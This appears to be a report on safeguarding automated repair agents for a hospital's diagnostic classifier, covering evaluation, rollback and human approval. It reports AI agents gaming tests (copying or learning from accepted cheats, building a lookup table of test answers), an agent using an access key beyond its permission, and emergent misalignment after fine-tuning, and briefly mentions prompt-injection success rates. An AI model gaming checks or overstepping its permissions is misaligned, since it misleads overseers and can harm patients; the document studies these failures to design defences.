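Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. A warning from an honest agent worked better when the cheat had not been accepted, and in one such experiment it lowered the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. After a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

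The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These rates may not apply to repairing classifiers, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Still, repair systems often use the kind of shared record that spread the cheating. AIRA2's agents build on candidates from a common database, and KC-Agent reuses fixes from its memory. If one of these fixes exploits the test, the hospital should delete it from the shared record, not just mark it as rejected, and start a new session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

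### Real improvements that hurt some patients

A correct score can fail to reveal harm to small groups because they have little weight in an average. Two of GPT-4's removal filters, for a body mass index above 39.6 and a fasting glucose above 154 mg/dL, would delete data from real patients. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for subgroups "that if removed could result in better performance for the model", but didn't ask it to distinguish errors from unusual people.

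Either filter would hardly affect the score in the simulator, where body mass index has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 4, and fasting glucose has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Before corruption, the filters would remove only about 13 and 16 patients in every 100,000, respectively. A real hospital would have far more patients like these. H-LLM's winning fixes in the main experiment deleted corrupt records, so these filters are examples of what the loop might try, not of harm it caused.

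Suppose that 4% of the hospital's patients have a body mass index above 39.6, and that retraining without them lowers the classifier's accuracy in this group from 80% to 60%. The overall score loses only

0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points.

A fix could lower accuracy from 80% to 60% for a group that makes up 4% of patients while raising it from 80% to 82% for everyone else. Overall accuracy would rise to 81.1%, so the loop would install the fix. Among 500 selection patients, the group has 20 members, and the new classifier gets 12 of them right instead of 16. Even someone who checked this group might attribute the difference to chance.

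Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), they used three standard algorithms to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. All three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, which a single figure for the average error would not have revealed.

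A fix can also hurt individual patients who don't belong to any obvious group. In the earlier example of a fix that raised accuracy from 80% to 83% on 500 patients, the new classifier corrected 30 mistakes and made 15 new ones. Another fix could reach the same 83% by correcting 60 mistakes and making 45 new ones. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old classifier would run into three times as many unexpected errors with the second fix. The loop should count new errors separately and, when two fixes have similar scores, choose the one that makes fewer new errors.

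Fixes that score the same on held-out data can also behave differently in use. Suppose the agent adds a column that counts each patient's recent HbA1c tests. Doctors order repeat tests when they suspect diabetes, so the column helps predict the diagnosis. The new classifier scores 83%, the same as one without the column. But patients on a first visit have no recent tests, and the new classifier will tend to classify them as healthy. If the held-out records contain few first visits, testing on more records of the same kind won't reveal the problem. The hospital could instead set the count to zero for all the held-out patients and score both classifiers again.

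### Side effects of fine-tuning a language model

If the deployed model is a language model, fine-tuning can change behaviour that the test doesn't cover. In PostTrainBench, an agent trained a small Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that training for one benchmark makes a model less general.

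Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Vaid cites, found a more alarming side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. Vaid also cites studies in which models that learned to exploit the grading on some tasks went on to do so on unrelated ones.

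Discharge letters are much more benign than insecure code. But if a repair agent fine-tunes the letter-reading model and tests only how well it finds diagnoses, it won't detect whether the model has also become more likely to follow harmful requests. The hospital can check by running the same safety tests before and after the repair, though these will only detect changes in the behaviour they cover.

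### Damage from the repair itself

A repair agent that can run commands may cause harm that doesn't affect the classifier's score. To fix the HbA1c error, for example, it might convert the values in the laboratory's shared table back to per cent. The diabetes classifier would recover, but any other department's software that had already switched to mmol/mol would misread the values.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists similar hazards: an agent deletes active files because their names match "old", makes 10,000 unintended calls to another service, or sends personal information to an outside search engine. The paper presents these as illustrations, not documented incidents.

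PostTrainBench documents a case of an agent exceeding its authority. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an access key for OpenAI's models, which it was allowed to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context, the text still available to the model. A key that worked only inside a separate scoring program would have prevented the misuse even if the rule was no longer in context.

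For the hospital, safer permissions might look like this:

- The agent can read a copy of the data with names and addresses removed, but not the live database.
- It can write only to its own working directory.
- It has no internet access and no passwords or keys for other services.
- It submits a proposed fix to a separate program, which is the only one that can install it.

The internet restriction also helps if somebody hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Newer models may resist them better, but an agent without network access can't send patient records to an attacker even if it is fooled.

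Permission limits don't stop an agent from doing harm with the access it has. An agent allowed to delete rows from its copy of the training table can delete the rows for the patients with the highest glucose. Strict limits also rule out some good repairs. An agent needs access to medication records to add a column for steroids, and if it can't change the laboratory interface, it can only work around a fault there.

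### Scoring outside the agent's reach

The simplest defence against false scores is to have a separate program hold the labels and compute every score, as in AIRA2's protocol, so the agent can't alter the measure. But the agent may still find the answers elsewhere. On a financial question-answering task, one of AIRA2's agents downloaded the original dataset from GitHub and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found this through a manual audit, which raised concerns about 5 of the 11 results in which AIRA2 had beaten the published record. At the hospital, the diagnoses of the selection patients might also appear in discharge letters, billing records or a backup, so the agent shouldn't be able to read those either.

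Protecting the scorer also doesn't ensure that a fix works for the right reason. Prasad and colleagues gave their agents a read-only evaluator, and the agents still exploited patterns in the data. A hidden test set without those patterns exposed the shortcuts. On the two tasks with numerical outcomes, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden set was about 1.0 for runs judged to be cheating and 0.01 for the others. Similarly, a final test on patients who appear nowhere else in the data would expose a classifier that recognises returning patients. It would not expose reliance on the column that counts HbA1c tests, because doctors would have ordered repeat tests for the new patients too.

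### Subgroup limits and non-inferiority tests

To protect smaller groups, the hospital can require each fix to perform acceptably in every group on a list, as well as overall. Checking only for a statistically significant drop from the current model isn't enough, because even a large drop may not be significant in a group of 20 patients.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The hospital decides in advance on a margin m, the loss of accuracy that it considers unacceptable. It then installs the fix only if the data rule out a loss that large:

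lower confidence limit for (accuracy of fix − accuracy of incumbent) > −m.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the group has 200 patients. The fix corrects 10 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, so the observed difference is zero. Its standard error is √20/200, or 2.2 points, and the one-sided 95% lower limit is −3.7 points, so the fix passes. If the group has only 20 patients, with one correction and one new mistake, the difference is again zero, but the lower limit is −11.6 points and the fix fails.

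The test therefore needs a lot of data. Suppose a fix is exactly as accurate in this group as the model it would replace, and the two disagree on 10% of patients. The test would need about 250 patients from the group for the fix to pass four times out of five. If the group makes up 4% of patients, the hospital needs 6,250 labelled patients, which takes about a month at 200 a day. Passing becomes harder as more groups are tested. If a harmless fix has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten separate groups, it passes in all ten only about 11% of the time.

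The margin can also let harm build up over several repairs. If five fixes each lower a group's accuracy by 4 points, each can pass with enough data, and the group's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. To prevent this, the hospital can compare each fix with the incumbent and also with either the same earlier version every time or a minimum accuracy. The test protects only the groups on the list, so a fix may do well for women and for people over 80 but badly for women over 80.

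### Selection that can return no solution

Thomas and colleagues build this kind of requirement into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution θ behaves unacceptably, and chooses a small probability δ. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns for data D, the algorithm must satisfy

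Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A simple version, which UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains in a tutorial, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into candidate data and safety data. The example code in UMass' *Safety Test* uses 40% for the first and 60% for the second, but the best split is an open question.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one solution that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
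3. Use the safety data to compute an upper confidence limit for g.
4. If the limit is zero or below, return the solution. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Suppose the hospital requires an error rate of at most 25% among patients with a body mass index above 39.6, with δ = 0.05. Then g(θ) is the error rate in this group minus 0.25. If the chosen fix misclassifies a share ê of the n group members in the safety data, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper limit

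ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − 0.25.

With an observed error rate of 18%, the result depends on the number of patients:

| Group members in the safety data | Upper limit for the error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48.6% | No solution found |
| 200 | 26.7% | No solution found |
| 400 | 24.1% | Return the fix |

If the hospital used its 400 final test patients as safety data, it could expect 16 of them to be in this group, as in the first row. To get 400 group members, it would need about 10,000 labelled patients, or 50 days of labels. A limit based on Student's t-test would be about 22.5% with 200 group members, so the fix would pass with half the data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses this test *quasi-Seldonian*, because the test relies on a reasonable assumption that is not exactly true.

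The loop should test only one fix on the safety data. If it tests 20 and installs any that passes, it has to divide δ by 20 to keep the same guarantee. With 400 group members, the upper limit then rises from 24.1% to 26.7%, and the fix in the example no longer passes.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, so they required that a new dosing policy not cause more low blood sugar than the current one. This amounts to a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. A standard algorithm often chose policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. It needed three to six months in an earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent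 Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017).

With δ = 0.05, an algorithm returns an unacceptable solution at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the solutions it does return can be unacceptable. Suppose a poor repair agent proposes 1,000 unacceptable fixes, and the hospital tests each on new safety data. Up to 50 could be expected to pass, and every fix the hospital installed would be harmful. The safety test limits the damage from bad proposals, but the agent still needs to diagnose problems well.

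The guarantee also assumes that the safety data are correctly labeled and represent future patients. And a result of "no solution found" isn't always safe, because it leaves the current model in service. That was acceptable in the insulin simulation, where safety was judged against the current policy. But after the HbA1c fault, the current model misclassifies nearly every healthy patient, so if the repair loop finds no solution, it should alert somebody instead of leaving the model in service.

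### Harms that nobody thought to measure

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. Subgroup limits and non-inferiority tests have the same limitation, since somebody has to name the group and choose the measure. Adding patients makes these tests more precise but doesn't increase the range of harms they cover.

The hospital can find some unexpected harms by running the old and new classifiers on all its recent patients and looking at those whose predictions change. This needs no labels and no list of groups. By day 40, the hospital has seen 8,000 patients since the shift. If the classifiers disagree on 9% of them, as in the example with 30 corrections and 15 new errors, the hospital has 720 patients to examine. If patients with a body mass index above 39.6 make up 4% of all patients but 12% of those 720, the fix changes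 their predictions three times as often as average, and someone should find out why.

This comparison doesn't show which of the two predictions is right, so a clinician would have to review some of the records. It also covers only the classifier's output, so it would miss the problems that converting a laboratory table causes in another department. Such harm is easier to foresee if the fix is small. A rule that converts HbA1c just before the classifier reads it affects only the classifier, while a rewritten data pipeline could affect every program that uses the data.

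## Releasing a repaired model, watching it and reversing it

Held-out records can't show whether the repaired classifier will work on future data from the feed, or what will happen when doctors act on its predictions. The hospital can find out by putting the classifier into service in stages, so that a bad fix doesn't reach every patient.

In *shadow running*, the new classifier makes a prediction for every incoming patient, but doctors see only the old classifier's predictions. For example, a fix might use medication records, which are all complete in the held-out data, but during a real visit the pharmacy's entry may not have arrived yet. A shadow run would reveal this on the first day, before any labels arrive and without harming anyone. Once the labels arrive, they can be used to test the new classifier on patients the agent couldn't have seen while building the fix.

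In a *canary release*, the new version serves a small share of live cases, such as 20%, and the incumbent serves the rest. This shows how people react to the new version's predictions. For example, doctors may start to ignore a classifier that flags twice as many patients. They may also order tests for patients whom the incumbent would have missed, which produces diagnoses that a shadow run would never generate. The drawback is that a fifth of the patients get predictions from an unproven model.

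*Rollback* restores the previous version, which limits how long a bad fix stays in service but doesn't undo decisions doctors have already made. The hospital also has to restore everything that belongs to the old model. If the repair changed both the classifier and the HbA1c conversion, restoring only the classifier would feed it values in the wrong unit. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback in fields such as healthcare can silently bring back a model that was retrained because of known faults. Rollback after the HbA1c unit change would do this.

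A fallback that doesn't depend on either version is therefore useful. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that control mobile networks. The system first recalibrates a degraded model, then fine-tunes it, then swaps in another registered model, and finally falls back on fixed rules. The hospital's fixed rule could be the ordinary diagnostic threshold for HbA1c, applied by a doctor who can see the unit.

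### How many patients a canary needs

Both classifiers can score each canary patient, even though doctors see only one prediction. As in the earlier paired comparison, only the patients on whom exactly one classifier is right help to tell them apart. If these make up a share ψ of all patients, and the true difference in accuracy is d, the number of labelled patients needed is about

n = (z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − d²))² / d².

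Here z₁ sets how often a useless fix passes, and z₂ sets how often a good one does. Sadeghian and colleagues use z₁ = 1, which lets a useless fix pass about 16% of the time, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives a good one an 80% chance of passing. If the classifiers differ on 9% of patients, the hospital needs about 340 labelled patients to detect a 3-point improvement and about 3,050 to detect a 1-point improvement. A stricter test that passes only 5% of useless fixes needs roughly twice as many patients.

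At 40 canary patients a day, collecting 340 patients takes eight or nine days, and the last of their labels arrives 30 days later. The hospital can therefore use a canary to detect a disastrous fix quickly only if the fix's effects are visible without labels.

### A state machine for retraining, alerts and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues combined these practices in a system called RAR, for Retrain-Alert-Rollback, which they published in November 2026. RAR uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and it is always in one of five states: normal service, two canary stages and two kinds of hold. From normal service it retrains the model only if three conditions are met:

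- **Drift:** a detector has raised an alarm.
- **Labels:** at least 70% of the cases in the retraining window have labels. The window starts at the estimated onset of the drift, so that the new model learns only from cases after the change.
- **Degradation:** the incumbent's accuracy has fallen at least 5 points below its level before the drift. RAR leaves the last 200 cases before the estimated onset out of the earlier figure, because a late alarm may mean that some of them had already drifted.

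When the detector raises an alarm, RAR trains a new model and starts a canary release, unless labels are scarce or accuracy has barely fallen. In those cases, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

1. In the first stage, the new model serves 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels.
2. In the second stage, it serves every case until 600 have labels, while the old model runs in shadow.

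RAR rolls back from either stage if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, or if it does worse than always predicting the most common outcome. The second check is needed because drift may have made the old model so inaccurate that a poor new model would pass the first. RAR also rolls back if the labels don't arrive by a deadline or if the inputs look corrupt, for example because a column's mean has moved more than three standard deviations or its values have stopped changing.

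RAR rolls back the new model only if it disagrees strongly with the old one and has started giving every case the same answer while the old model's answers still vary. The second condition is needed because a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case if the definition of the outcome has reversed.

At the end of the second stage, RAR counts the cases that only the new model got right (b) and those that only the old one got right (c). It promotes the new model if

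(b − c)/√(b + c) ≥ 1.

With 30 and 15 cases, the result is 2.24 and RAR promotes the new model. With 24 and 21, the result is 0.45 and RAR goes back to the old one.

How long RAR waits to retrain after a rollback depends on the cause. If the inputs were corrupt, RAR blocks all retraining until it has received 200 clean cases in a row or 5,000 cases in total. If the new model was simply poor, RAR waits for 1,500 cases, but it can retrain sooner if accuracy collapses, labels are available and the inputs are clean. Using one long pause for both causes would also stop RAR from retraining repeatedly on corrupt data, but it could block a necessary repair when real drift follows soon after a fault.

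On the stream designed to test this, the separate holds made no difference because an unrelated rollback had changed the timing. Sadeghian and colleagues then built another stream with a fault, followed by 500 clean cases and then real drift. In all 30 runs, a fixed pause of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived, while RAR's hold had already ended. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed pause. This proves that a fixed pause can block retraining when real drift arrives, but not that this is common. If the drift had come 200 cases earlier, both systems would have been blocked.

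### Counting the cost of a repair

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its net utility,

U = correct predictions − C_r N_r − C_a N_a − C_b N_b,

where N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and the C terms are their costs. The unit is one wrong prediction. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining and a rollback 20%, so the only cost left to set is that of a retraining, which the paper calls ρ.

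Suppose a policy predicts correctly for 8,300 of 10,000 patients and uses four retrainings, ten alerts and two rollbacks, which together count as 4.9 retrainings. If the hospital does nothing, it predicts correctly for 8,000. The policy therefore avoids 300 wrong predictions. If one retraining counts as much as ρ wrong predictions, the policy is better than doing nothing when 4.9ρ is less than 300, or ρ is less than about 61.

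The cost of a retraining depends on what the hospital includes. If a wrong prediction costs $50 and the computing for a repair costs $100, ρ is 2. If checking each new version also takes $10,000 of staff time, ρ is about 200. The formula as tested treats every error as equally bad, but a missed case of diabetes may do more harm than an unnecessary blood test.

### Where RAR won and lost

The test used 13 data streams. Eight were real, including electricity prices, flight delays, forest types and insect sensors, and the other five were made by adding artificial drift or corruption to real streams. The six baselines were to do nothing, retrain on a schedule, retrain after every alarm, only send alerts, retrain after every alarm and use a canary release, and retrain only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

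RAR did not beat the other policies in most conditions, although Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that it would. When a retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, scheduled retraining or retraining after every alarm had the best average score on every stream, though several policies were practically tied on the poker stream, which has no drift. RAR beat retraining after every alarm on only three of the 13 streams.

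The canary was part of the problem. At the same low cost, removing it raised RAR's utility on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on one. RAR can roll back only during a canary, so this change removed rollback too. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retrainings raised utility. The canary had rejected many models that would have helped. Even if the canary measures accuracy precisely on a few hundred cases, that sample may also be a poor guide to the next 10,000.

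RAR also did worse than retraining after every alarm on the stream meant to show the value of rollback. The experimenters changed the units of some values in the flight data and deleted others, keeping both faults too small for RAR's input checks to catch. RAR rolled back poor models after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs, but it made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than retraining, out of 539,383 flights, and was behind in all 30 runs. The relation between the inputs and delays had never changed, so RAR gained nothing by training only on cases after the supposed onset. Its models learned from roughly 1,900 to 2,300 labelled cases instead of 2,700, and the decision tree they used needed a lot of data.

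RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of costs in which it beat doing nothing, scheduled retraining and retraining after every alarm, all at once:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices with corruption, then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types with gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
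| Electricity prices with abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, a needless retraining costs so little that preventing it isn't worth the delay. Above them, even RAR's few retrainings cost more than they gain. On the five streams with artificial changes, RAR retrained one eighth to one third as often before the change as the policy that retrained after every alarm. However, the four streams where RAR won come from only two original datasets. RAR had no winning range on four other streams, and on the remaining five the runs gave conflicting results.

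The policy that weighed benefit against cost was harder for RAR to beat. It multiplies the estimated loss of accuracy by the expected number of cases until the next alarm. A loss of 5 percentage points over 4,000 cases means 200 more wrong predictions, so the policy would retrain if the cost of retraining was equivalent to fewer than 200 wrong predictions. This policy beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when the retraining cost was 10 or less. When the cost was 100, RAR did better on five streams.

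RAR's results differed between streams partly because some streams changed faster than it could replace a model. When labels arrive 800 cases late, RAR takes at least 6,390 cases after drift begins to promote a new model. It beat retraining after every alarm, even at low cost, on an insect-sensor stream whose changes were at least 25,497 cases apart. It lost on three of the four streams that changed too quickly for it to finish, and there was no clear difference on the fourth.

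By the same formulas, RAR would be very slow at the hospital. A 30-day delay amounts to 6,000 patients, so the labels condition requires a retraining window of at least 20,000 patients. RAR would retrain after 100 days and finish the canary after about 170, which is too long for the hospital to leave the HbA1c fault unaddressed.

These results are evidence against routine canaries when retraining on recent data takes few resources, but they apply less to a repair agent. Every new model in the study came from the same training code, so few could go badly wrong in unexpected ways. An agent that writes its own code might skip every letter it can't read, as in the earlier example. A short canary that checks for missing or constant predictions would need few resources and catch such failures without waiting for labels.

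### A risk bound from audited labels

RAR keeps the old model in service while it waits for evidence. Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, introduced in March, stops making automatic predictions unless it can show that the error rate is acceptable. It picks cases at random from a recent window of 1,024, requests their labels and calculates the error rate r among them. It then adds a margin for chance:

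U = r + √(ln(π²n²/(6δₜ))/(2n)), with δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²),

where n is the number of audited cases, t counts the time steps and δ is the permitted chance of failure, 5% in the experiments.

An ordinary 95% limit is valid for one look at a sample of fixed size. If someone checks it every day and stops when it looks good, the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Drift2Act divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes and time steps, so with 95% probability none of its limits is ever too low. Choosing cases at random also prevents the bias that arises when only flagged patients get a confirmatory test.

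If the bound is 20% or lower, the controller chooses among low-cost actions: doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model to recent unlabelled inputs, or requesting more labels. To choose, it estimates the current kind of drift and looks up how much each action helped in simulations of that kind. Above 20%, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or, if that isn't possible yet, a retraining. It can roll back at most once every 400 steps and retrain at most once every 800, and it has a budget of 3,000 labels. A retraining costs 12 units, a rollback 1.5 and a label 0.05.

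On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the results were:

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the risk limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The numbers in the table don't fit the paper's definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the onset of drift until the risk falls to the limit. A system that takes 62 steps to recover must therefore spend 62 steps above the limit, but the table reports zero. At least one of the two columns must measure something else.

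The margin would also prevent the system from ever making an automatic prediction. The controller audits at most 64 cases per step, which makes the margin at least 31 percentage points, so the bound would exceed the 20% limit even if the audit found no errors. Meeting the limit would take about 180 error-free cases at the first step and about 370 by the thousandth. The experiments may have pooled labels from several steps or used a different margin.

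The idea is still useful for the hospital, because handing patients to doctors is a better response to the HbA1c fault than keeping either version of the classifier. But the bound describes only cases whose labels have arrived. In the experiments, increasing the label delay from 50 to 100 steps lengthened recovery from 62 to 78. The hospital's bound would always be a month out of date, so the hospital would also need to check the incoming values.

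### Learning when to retrain

A system could also learn from experience when an update is worthwhile. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries actions and learns from the rewards which one suits each situation. After each batch of 200 cases, the bandit either updates the model or waits. Its reward is the change in performance, minus penalties for computing time and for updating, plus a small bonus for waiting when drift is low. Like the upper-confidence-bound search described earlier, it adds a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain.

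On 120,000 flights, the bandit updated the model after 1.6% of batches and reached an average F1-score of 0.207. A schedule that updated after every tenth batch reached 0.172, and a drift threshold reached 0.155. The bandit also used 88% less computing time than the schedule, although this saved only about two seconds.

The F1-scores are poor evidence that the bandit learned to time updates well. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that called every flight late would have an F1-score of about 0.30, higher than under any of these policies. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and the bandit reached only 0.506 and the schedule 0.509. When Valli V and Ji delayed the labels by ten batches, the F1-score rose slightly, which would be surprising if timely updates were improving the model.

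The bandit's behaviour also depended heavily on the reward. When the reward used accuracy instead of F1, the bandit made 169 updates per run instead of 8, and its F1-score fell from 0.229 to 0.181. A bandit also needs many attempts to learn from, so if a hospital's classifier needs only three repairs a year, a rule based on estimated costs is more practical.

### How small losses add up

All of these methods judge one update at a time, so small losses can still add up over a series, as in the earlier example where a group lost 4 points with each of five fixes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem in medical algorithms and calls it *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. In those trials, each new drug can be "not much worse" than the last until the newest is hardly better than a placebo.

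They call an update acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Suppose the hospital measures sensitivity (the share of diabetes cases the classifier finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 2 points for each. The following series satisfies the rule at every step:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
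|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Update 1 | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Update 2 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Update 3 | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Update 4 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Update 10 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each update lowers one measure by 2 points and raises the other by half a point. After ten updates, five lowering each measure, both are 7.5 points lower, even though the hospital measured both without error and every update raised one of them.

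Measurement error adds to the decline. Suppose the margin is 2 points of accuracy, and over several years an agent proposes 100 fixes that are each slightly more than 2 points worse than the current version. A test at the 5% level will approve about five of them, which together lower accuracy by more than 10 points.

Comparing each update with the original model instead of the current version prevents a steady decline, but it doesn't protect later gains. If good updates have raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, the hospital could still accept one that lowers it to 78%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without a guarantee on the overall error rate.

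They propose two policies with guarantees. One limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad, and applies a similar limit to the versions that serve as benchmarks for later updates. Both policies combine three statistical methods:

- **Gate-keeping** puts the comparisons in order, so a candidate has to pass one before it can go on to the next. A fix might have to pass against older approved versions before the hospital compares it with the current one.
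- **Group-sequential testing** checks a candidate at several planned times as data accumulate, and divides the permitted error among these checks. A clearly good fix can pass early.
- **Alpha-investing** treats the permitted error as a budget. The hospital might start with 5% and spend 1% on each test. A fix that passes earns some of the budget back, while five failures in a row use it up, so an agent that proposes mostly bad fixes soon runs out of tests.

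In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates that simpler policies would have approved. They test each proposed fix only on data that arrive after the proposal, so the agent can't have fitted the fix to the test data.

The guarantees assume that the patient population and the data source don't change, which is a serious limitation for a repair loop. After the HbA1c fault, the original classifier performs very poorly on current data, so almost any fix would pass a comparison with it. To make the comparison fair, the hospital would have to run the original on converted values, so it has to keep old versions runnable, not just record their scores.

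### When the test data wear out

Collecting data from new test patients for every update takes time, so a hospital may want to reuse the old test set. But the agent can keep what it learns from each test result for later repairs, in its notes or in a memory like KC-Agent's. A test set that was new in January may therefore be fairly unreliable by December, even if the agent was never shown a label.

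Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, start from the same counting argument as the one-bit version of the ladder. If the agent learns only whether each of ten updates passed, the number of possible proposals doubles with each answer, for a total of

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

The usual correction for several tests, called the Bonferroni correction, then has to allow for 1,023 updates instead of ten. If a fix and the incumbent disagree on 45 of 500 test patients, the number on which the fix must be right depends on how the hospital uses the data:

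| Use of the test data | Wins needed out of 45 | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 29 | 2.6 points |
| Ten updates, all chosen in advance | 32 | 3.8 points |
| Ten updates, each chosen after seeing earlier results | 36 | 5.4 points |

The last requirement would block most ordinary improvements. It is stricter than necessary because successive versions of a classifier make many of the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one useless version passes by luck.

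Feng and colleagues account for this correlation and use procedures that pass a successful update's error allowance on to later ones, so a developer with a good record faces easier tests. In their experiments, these procedures controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more beneficial updates than the earlier methods. However, they don't make an old test set represent new patients, so after another shift the hospital needs new test data even if it has used the old set only once.

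## What people must approve, and what the rules require

A hospital has to decide which fixes its repair agent may install alone and which need a person's agreement. Rauba and colleagues designed self-healing systems to work without constant human intervention, but they note that parts of healthcare have avoided automated retraining altogether. Between these extremes, people can control repairs in several ways:

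- **Limits set in advance:** people decide which kinds of fix the agent may make, which data it may use and what score a fix must reach.
- **Approval:** nothing changes until a person agrees.
- **Supervision:** the fix goes into service at once, while somebody watches it and can stop it.
- **Audit:** somebody checks a sample of past fixes, for example every month.

The right choice depends on how much harm a bad fix could do, how easily the hospital could reverse it, and how soon anyone would notice. Restoring an old classifier may take minutes, but if only the labels can reveal a mistake, the hospital won't know about it for 30 days. By then the classifier will have assessed 6,000 patients, and a fix that lowered accuracy by 5 points will have caused 300 extra wrong predictions. Supervision therefore works only when people can see a failure without labels.

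Four fixes for the diabetes classifier call for different controls:

| Fix | What happens if it is wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Send patients with an impossible age, such as 188, to a doctor instead of the classifier | A few patients get no prediction | Automatic, with a monthly audit |
| Convert HbA1c readings above 20 to per cent just before the classifier reads them | Many predictions could be wrong, but the converted values would look odd within hours | Automatic, with supervision |
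| Retrain the classifier after a committee changes the definition of diabetes | Errors may stay hidden for a month | Approval by an engineer and a clinician |
| Convert the values in the laboratory's shared table | Other departments' software may misread them | Outside the agent's limits, so the laboratory decides |

Limits set in advance apply to all four, because permissions have to keep the agent away from the shared table whatever it proposes.

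More people should be able to stop a fix than to install one. A laboratory technician who sees absurd HbA1c values should be able to stop the conversion without finding the engineer who approved it. Doctors should then apply the ordinary diagnostic threshold, as in the fallback described earlier, until someone with authority decides what to do.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose a committee has lowered the diagnostic threshold, and the agent wants to retrain the classifier on patients diagnosed since then. A useful approval record might contain the following:

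| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and evidence | New definition 80%, coding fault 15%, other causes 5%. In 48 of 50 charts that a clinician checked, the recorded diagnosis matched the new definition. |
| Every fix tried | 23 attempts: 3 crashed and 20 scored between 66% and 81% on the selection data. |
| Final test on 400 patients | 80%, against 70% for the incumbent. The fix corrects 50 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, a gain of 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14). |
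| Patients with a body mass index above 39.6 | A gain of 6 points on 16 patients (95% interval roughly −15 to +27). |
| Exact change | Same inputs and type of model, trained only on patients seen since the new definition. |
| Way back | The old version is ready to run but follows the old definition, so doctors would apply the new threshold instead. |

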